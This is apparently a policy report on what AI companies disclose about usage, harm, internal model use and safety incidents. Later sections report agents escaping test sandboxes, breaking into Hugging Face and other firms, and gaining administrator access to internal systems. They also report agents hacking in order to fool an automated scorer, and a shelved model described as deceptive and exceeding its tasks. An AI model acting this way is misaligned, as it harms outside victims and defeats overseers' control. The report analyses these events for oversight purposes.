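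Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their conversations. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

That last finding is reassuring for a company that sells automation, and it may be correct, but the sample cannot show how automation affects workers in general. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions, so the survey would have missed anyone who lost a job to AI and had no reason to use Claude.

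OpenAI updated its dataset on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work's share of requests from individual accounts had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. He found in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice was now the largest category, at 28.1%, and that coding help had fallen to 4.6%.

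The number of work requests to ChatGPT may have risen even though their share fell. It would have risen if total requests grew by more than about 60%, and ChatGPT's weekly users alone have grown roughly sixfold since the summer of 2024. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also excludes company accounts and Codex, its coding product, so an employee who switches from a personal account to an employer's is no longer counted. OpenAI says the data probably understate business and technical use.

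### How many people in distress

OpenAI published its best-known figures on harm in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, by the Australian Psychological Society, calculated that the first group amounted to 1.2 million people and the second to 560,000.

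When a problem is this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong total. Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users had such conversations, and that the classifier found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of users. It would flag 800,000 people correctly and 400,000 by mistake. A third of its flags would be wrong, even though it classified 99.95% of users correctly.

The classifier could also miss people, which would make the true number higher than the published one. Three quite different situations would all have led OpenAI to report 1.2 million:

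| People who really had such conversations | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.6 million | 800,000 | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 1.2 million |

To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know how often the classifier wrongly flags someone and how often it misses someone in real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI did not give either rate with its estimate, but it warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

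An outsider would also need to know how many of the same people appear each week. The total for a year could range from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to more than 60 million, if they are always different. Figures by age and country would help doctors and regulators decide where to look first.

None of this would show whether ChatGPT had made anyone's distress worse. About 5% of American adults report in the US government's annual survey on drug use and health that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million users will have many at risk. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

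OpenAI did publish some evidence on how ChatGPT responds. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses meeting OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 27% to 92% for psychosis. OpenAI used deliberately difficult conversations for these tests, so the failure rate among the 1.2 million could be higher or lower than the 9% in the suicide tests, and nobody outside the company has the real rate.

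The unit a company chooses can also make a problem look large or small. In September 2025, OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT use found that 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflection. The researchers called this "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. The same study estimated that people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million.

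### Countries, industries and jobs

OpenAI first published figures for individual countries in August 2026. *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the second quarter. But a ranking does not show whether the leading country uses ChatGPT twice as much as the tenth or 20 times as much, and a country can rise because others fall. The data on types of use are better because OpenAI gives them as shares. In October it published *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), which covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

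Companies publish less about particular industries. In November, Anthropic released an unusually detailed study of scientific research, based on 207,049 sessions. Researchers were analysing data in 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of the sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding product, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. OpenAI publishes a separate series on business customers. Consumer data does not cover hospitals or banks that use a model under a business contract, though a mistake there could affect many people who never chose to use AI.

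Researchers can see from conversation logs what people ask for, but not whether an employer later hired fewer staff. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation. OpenAI presents this as workers gaining new abilities, such as a small-business owner who can review a contract alone. That may well be good for the owner, but it could also mean less work for a lawyer, and the messages don't show how often that happens.

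Some companies have studied employment more directly. In *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork studied job postings and found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by the company's own economists (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as it used more AI agents. This is bad news for graduates, but Anthropic had some reason to publish the study, which also reports that its staff produced more code and closed more sales.

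### Military and government use

Companies disclose far less about governments' use of their models. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The announcements included the contracts' value and general purpose, but not how often military staff would use the models or which decisions the models would inform. The consumer datasets exclude this kind of use.

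Even the company's leaders may not have some of this information. In 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had been used in a particular military strike. Armed forces run some AI models on classified networks, where the developer may not be able to see individual conversations, and they have obvious reasons not to tell a supplier about an operation.

But his answer makes it harder to rely on companies' own limits. Earlier that year, Anthropic publicly refused to lift its restrictions on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If a company cannot find out how a customer used its model, the company and everyone else have to trust the customer to respect such limits.

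Companies could still disclose more without endangering an operation, including which agencies they have contracts with, whether they have waived any of their usual rules for those agencies, and whether the contracts allow them to investigate suspected violations. An inspector with a security clearance could examine how the agencies use the AI and report only whether that use stayed within the rules.

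### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might cause. The magazine also reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company as well as do rigorous research.

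OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had responded internally that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the team did rigorous analysis, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that OpenAI had broadened its economic research.

The staff accounts are good evidence that people on the team thought OpenAI preferred favourable results. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding, because the report did not identify a completed study and describe its findings. OpenAI's reply does not settle the main accusation either, since a team can do rigorous work on everything it publishes and still not be free to publish on some questions.

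OpenAI's publications since then have been mixed. It titled its post about the October data "ChatGPT's expanding world of work", although work's share of requests had dropped by more than a third. But OpenAI let anyone download the data, and Rijo's headline reported the drop. A company has less control over the message when it releases its figures along with its own account of them. It could go further by announcing each study's questions before it has the results and committing to publish the answers. Outsiders would then notice if a study never appeared.

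### Research access, surveys and compulsory reports

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study Claude's use. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy problems, confidential information, details that could help with misuse, and inaccuracies, but did not let it object to a conclusion because it was embarrassing.

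The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. An AI company might not think to ask whether people use AI for them.

Anthropic still had a lot of control. It chose three research groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and decided what to release. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and gave the researchers a reason each time. The pilot left out business customers. The researchers also could not read any conversations, so they could not directly check whether Claude had classified them correctly.

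Privacy limits how much this approach can reveal. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The team could not, but it linked one group of conversations to a well-known open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. That will protect people better, but it will also hide rare problems, because a problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear only about 25 times in a sample of 250,000.

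Users could also supply the data themselves. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, recommends that companies build tools for donating conversations to researchers. Researchers could then read what people actually wrote, and the company would not choose the researchers or their questions. But volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and few people would donate the conversations they are most ashamed of.

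Researchers can survey people about their AI use without the companies' cooperation. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which they did regularly and which they used AI for. They then compared the results with published data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but had to leave out Google because it had not released its task-level data.

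No two of the four sources agreed closely, with all correlations between them below 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural, because the survey counts workers and the companies count chats. But much of it seems to arise because the classifiers lack information about the user's job. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract is doing legal work, but a classifier may record it as editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI's effect on each occupation are likely to be inaccurate if they rely on company chat data.

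David Deming is a named author of both the survey and OpenAI's dataset, so the two are not fully independent. Surveys are also limited because people forget what they used AI for or prefer not to admit it, and they cannot report how often a classifier flagged them or what a military customer did. But for questions about ordinary work, a good survey is probably the best check available, because it covers people who use any company's product or none.

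To learn about harm and government use, outsiders depend on records that only the company or its customer holds. An authority can demand some of these records. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Such an order can require internal documents, but it covers only the questions the authority has at the time.

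A regulator could require every large company to report regularly, using the same definitions, how many users it flagged for each kind of serious harm, how it chose the sample, and how often its classifier was wrong. Companies would then have a reason to make the numbers look better. The easiest way would be to make the classifier less sensitive, which would reduce the number of people flagged without helping any of them. The regulator could guard against this by having clinicians label a confidential sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

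## What companies say about internal models and future plans

Customer statistics leave out some of the heaviest users of AI models, the staff of the companies that build them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures on internal deployment. OpenAI has also set a date by which it hopes to automate much of its research.

### Why a model matters before release

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if a company uses it for work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, producing training data, evaluating other models or doing safety research. A model that customers can buy also counts if staff use it for such work.

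When a model makes a mistake in a customer's code, the damage is usually limited to that customer's product, but a mistake in the code that trains a model can affect the next model and everyone who uses it. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a misaligned or hijacked model could deliberately distort safety research, hide exploitable flaws in code or poison the data that its successor learns from. If the company then uses the successor to check its systems, it may be relying on a compromised model to find the problem.

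People who follow only product launches can miss all of this. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a model can help build its successor while the public record still covers only earlier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had to use a chart of spending by OpenAI's researchers to guess when they got access to the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, a date OpenAI could easily have published.

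### Fifteen questions for companies

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions in four categories. The table gives two from each category, starting with the one they consider most urgent.

| Category | Sample questions | How answering could hurt the company | What to keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones? What share of internal computing use goes to them? | Rivals learn its research strategy or hear of a new model early | Exact computing figures |
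| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? Which kinds of task do the models do? | Rivals learn its working methods, and heavy reliance on AI attracts scrutiny | Where in the training process it uses models, and how independently they work |
| Safeguards | What protections are in place? Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers or misaligned models learn the weak points | Monitoring methods and detailed test results |
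| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? Which uses does it prohibit? | Poor internal procedures damage its reputation | Staff access and audit details |

Charnock and colleagues propose a tiered approach for every category, with public summaries and confidential details. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The researchers prefer these regular reports to an added section in each system card, because a card would miss work unrelated to the model being released.

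Of the eight questions, the one about human review is probably the most useful relative to the effort and disclosure it requires. A company can answer it with one percentage and a short description, without revealing how it trains its models. The description matters because "reviewed" could mean that an engineer read every line or approved another model's summary.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that governance questions may lead a company to examine its own practices less closely if it expects to publish its findings. A company could also point to a rival's weak rules to justify its own.

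### What OpenAI's report answers

OpenAI issued two reports on internal use in the autumn of 2026, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out on 6 September, and the second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

The November report's main figure covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of these tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model.

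The mix of tasks staff delegated also changed between March and October, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks in both months. If monitoring grew from 10% to 65% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, so better agents probably explain a good part of the real increase. OpenAI could show how much they explain by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks.

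Of the 15 questions, the report best answers which kinds of task the models do, and it partly answers how long they work without human steering. In October, each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and over two-thirds of researchers typically had four or more running at once at the busiest point of the day. But a task that would take a person four hours may take an agent ten minutes, so these figures do not show how long agents worked unsupervised.

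The report also gives some information about how one model contributed to another. Researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, while Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published the researchers' complaints about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop" as well as their praise.

The November report has no separate section on safeguards and governance. It counts the lines of code that researchers changed, which measures how much work they did but not how well anyone checked it. OpenAI has answered some of the remaining questions in other documents, including descriptions of how it monitors its coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. Readers have to find these documents and work out whether they still apply to the models in the latest figures.

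### What Anthropic reported about itself

In September Anthropic published three measurements of its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research.

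By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, it diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so it may have misjudged its own contribution.

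Anthropic's figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic estimates the share of its research that AI leads, while OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive. A company that delegated only a few easy tasks could report a 90% success rate even if AI led hardly any of its research.

Anthropic's report comes closer than OpenAI's to answering the questions about safeguards, because one of its measurements concerns the company's ability to see and stop what agents do on its systems. It also answers part of the question about how independently models work. The computing figures are somewhat relevant to the capability questions, but Charnock and colleagues ask specifically how much internal use goes to internally deployed models. None of the three measurements covers who may use these models or which uses Anthropic prohibits.

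Anthropic's August Risk Report had a public and a private version, and Brinsa compares what each said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to a doubling, which is a warning sign under its safety framework.

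METR did see the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate covered only well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

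### Targets without stopping conditions

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision to advance both AI and alignment. In its September report, OpenAI said it had met an earlier goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its agents' unaided success rate was 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

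Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, was less specific about timing. It said that a system able to design its own successor was not inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

OpenAI promises to respond to an "unacceptable safety risk" with steps that include slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In its September report, OpenAI does not define an unacceptable risk, specify who would decide to stop work, or explain what would allow work to resume. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but OpenAI does not say in the report what role, if any, the committee would have in halting research.

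OpenAI gave a useful account of pausing some of its training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Some other work continued under tighter controls.

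On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and imposed a second restriction, moving the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power used by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

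A promise to stop work on one model may do little to slow research overall, because the company can use the same computers for other research. To address this, the think tank IFP has proposed setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources to other uses, such as running existing models and building applications.

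OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for more than his company has promised. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described a specific commitment that Pachocki suggested in November. Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally indicates a more capable model.

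A commitment like this would specify both what triggers a stop and what ends it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a chart of their loss over time, which companies rarely do. But loss does not reflect what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, including much of its ability to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without getting any closer to the limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks any full system of limits would have to make up for its weaknesses.

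A company that pauses releases can still use new models internally. In November, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models. If its staff keep using newer ones, the gap between what they know and what the public can test will grow.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

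Jain's statement is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to delay a product for safety reasons. It also fits the September report, in which the company said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But an outsider couldn't judge how strict the standard was without knowing the model's scores and the scores it had to reach. Companies normally publish system cards with releases, so a shelved model may never get one.

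An outsider would also need to know whether staff kept using the model. Cancelling a release protects customers, but a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions could do more harm with access to a company's training systems than in a customer's chat window. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Charnock and colleagues ask how a company's internal and public models are related. The answer would help establish whether the new model was a corrected version of GPT-6.1 and whether GPT-6.1 had helped build it.

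### A proposal to make companies report

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the group's framework in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on 26 October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. California already requires companies to summarize the risks from internal use of their models, but the proposal would give federal officials a closer look at AI's role in development.

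OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. Disagreement is therefore more likely over what companies must report, and to whom, than over whether they should report.

A serious objection is that such reports could help rivals, and Anthropic has already acted on this concern by redacting METR's evidence. Companies could avoid most of the problem by reporting confidentially to the government. They could still publish broad trends, such as whether AI's share of their research had doubled, without explaining how they achieved the increase.

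Nobody has settled on a good measure of automated research. OpenAI calls its own efforts to measure it preliminary and warns that easily collected figures, such as the amount of code its researchers write, are hard to interpret. A legal definition could also invite manipulation. If a law counted only tasks that AI led, a company could reduce its total by having an engineer approve each step. But without a common definition, every company will choose its own, and outsiders will be unable to compare companies. Regulators could make manipulation harder by requiring several measures, including computing power, agents' running time and the share of changes that people review.

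Reports would also cost money. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much, but they expect most of the work to be listing the internal models and setting up a reporting process. After that, large developers could reuse material they already prepare for system cards and regulators. Smaller companies with fewer such documents would find reporting harder. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that, given a list of required disclosures, companies may publish nothing beyond it.

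The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can readily check the reports without access to the models and the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could use a false report against them later. That deterrent is weak if a false report is unlikely to be discovered. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measures like those it published in September. Under a compulsory scheme, the government could demand similar access from companies that do not volunteer it.

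## How safety incidents and internal concerns become public

Before news of a safety incident leaves an AI company, someone has to notice the incident and the company has to decide what kind of event it was. Someone then has to tell the victim, the authorities and the public. The company controls most of these steps, and the news can stop at any of them.

| Step | Who controls it | How the news can stop there |
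|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The company's monitoring staff, or a victim with monitoring of its own | Nobody is watching, or the alert looks routine |
| Deciding what it was | Security staff and their managers | They fix a technical fault and miss the model's behaviour |
| Telling the victim | The company, unless the victim finds out first | The company does not know whose systems its model reached |
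| Telling the authorities | The company or the victim, unless officials ask | No law requires a report, or the company decides that the event does not qualify |
| Telling the public | Anyone who knows | Lawyers advise silence, or a contract requires it |

A victim outside the company has its own records of an incident and reasons to make it public. But if a model damages only its developer's systems, the developer controls every step of disclosure until an employee or an official intervenes.

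### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble three times.

In late May, one team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to the technical report OpenAI published two months later, responders traced the alert to agents that were using a software service as an improvised message board during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service until it stopped working, the security team found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. The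 team revoked the agents' access, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and let testing resume the next day.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responding on 5 July did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. The leaders treated the event as a software flaw. The software's maker heard about it within a day, so OpenAI could evidently report a problem quickly when it fitted a familiar category.

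Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

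On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of them. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July.

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after it linked activity on its own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face. But by then the break-in had been over for eight days, and Hugging Face had been publicly looking for its attacker for five. OpenAI's 19 July alert concerned the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to connect that activity to the attack. A victim with poorer monitoring might never have learned who was responsible.

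### How OpenAI's account changed

In the first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had caused the break-in and called its findings preliminary. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" and described its test environment as highly isolated. It did not mention the sighting in May or the events of 27 June and 5 July. It had informed its own Safety and Security Committee, Hugging Face and the maker of the software, but it did not mention telling any public authority.

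A week later, OpenAI added that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted this seven-bullet update with the 23-page report Hugging Face published at the same time.

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had then compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's 37-page technical report followed on 26 August and included the earlier warnings. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report still left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents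 had departed from what the researchers asked for.

On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August technical report disclosed that on 19 July a model from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training differed from Astra's and that it had no plans to release the model. The July statement and the August disclosure can both be true, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know in July about the access to OpenAI's systems.

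Early statements about a complicated incident will always need correcting, but a company that waited until it was certain would leave other potential victims uninformed. This does not apply to the warnings before the attack, because OpenAI's staff had recorded them at the time. OpenAI took about three months to tell the public what one of its teams had seen in May.

### What METR was allowed to investigate

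OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They corrected OpenAI's initial conclusion, reached in July, that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

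The terms of the investigation shaped what it could find:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed to answer seven questions. These excluded the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of its safeguards and the way it handled the incident.
- **Evidence.** OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice after they asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away.
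- **Editing.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the agreement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it.
- **Money.** METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

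The researchers could not read so many long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, estimated in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model accounted for about 5% of the activity.

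METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The researchers acknowledged that this pressure, which no contract term would reveal, had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, and the corrected motive shows that the researchers did not just repeat the company's account. It contains almost nothing on whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. METR has called for more than this agreement allowed. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, and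 to examine how a model's training and circumstances produced its motives.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies soon disclosed break-ins of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a further case.

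Meta confirmed one break-in by its AI model, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| What became public | Who spoke first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days after it began |
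| OpenAI's responsibility for it | OpenAI, 21 July | 10 days after it began, 1 day after OpenAI made the connection |
| The agents' message boards in May | OpenAI, 5 August | 12 weeks after the first message |
| The sighting by OpenAI staff in May | OpenAI, 26 August | About 3 months after the sighting |
| Four incidents involving Claude | Anthropic, 30 July to 9 September | 9 to 50 days after OpenAI's first statement |
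| A break-in by a Meta model | Meta confirmed it in August | Up to 6 weeks after OpenAI's first statement |
| Break-ins by Gemini at three companies | Google confirmed them in September | 6 to 10 weeks after OpenAI's first statement |

The times for Anthropic, Meta and Google measure how soon each company followed OpenAI, not how long it had known. All three made their disclosures within about ten weeks of OpenAI's statement. The attack may have prompted them to search their own logs, or reporters may have started asking questions. Admitting a break-in also does a company less harm when its largest rival has just admitted a worse one.

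These cases are probably a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, though many may have been much less serious.

### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

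According to an allegation reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not disclosed roughly two-thirds of the incidents to the public.

The gap alone does not prove that OpenAI concealed anything serious. An agent that briefly reached a blocked website and an agent that broke into a company might both count as a loss of control. OpenAI may also have found some of the incidents only recently, while searching old logs. It could clear up much of the doubt by publishing when each incident happened, when staff noticed it and how much harm it did.

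Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If his account is accurate, neither the subpoena nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the state has given him a full list of incidents.

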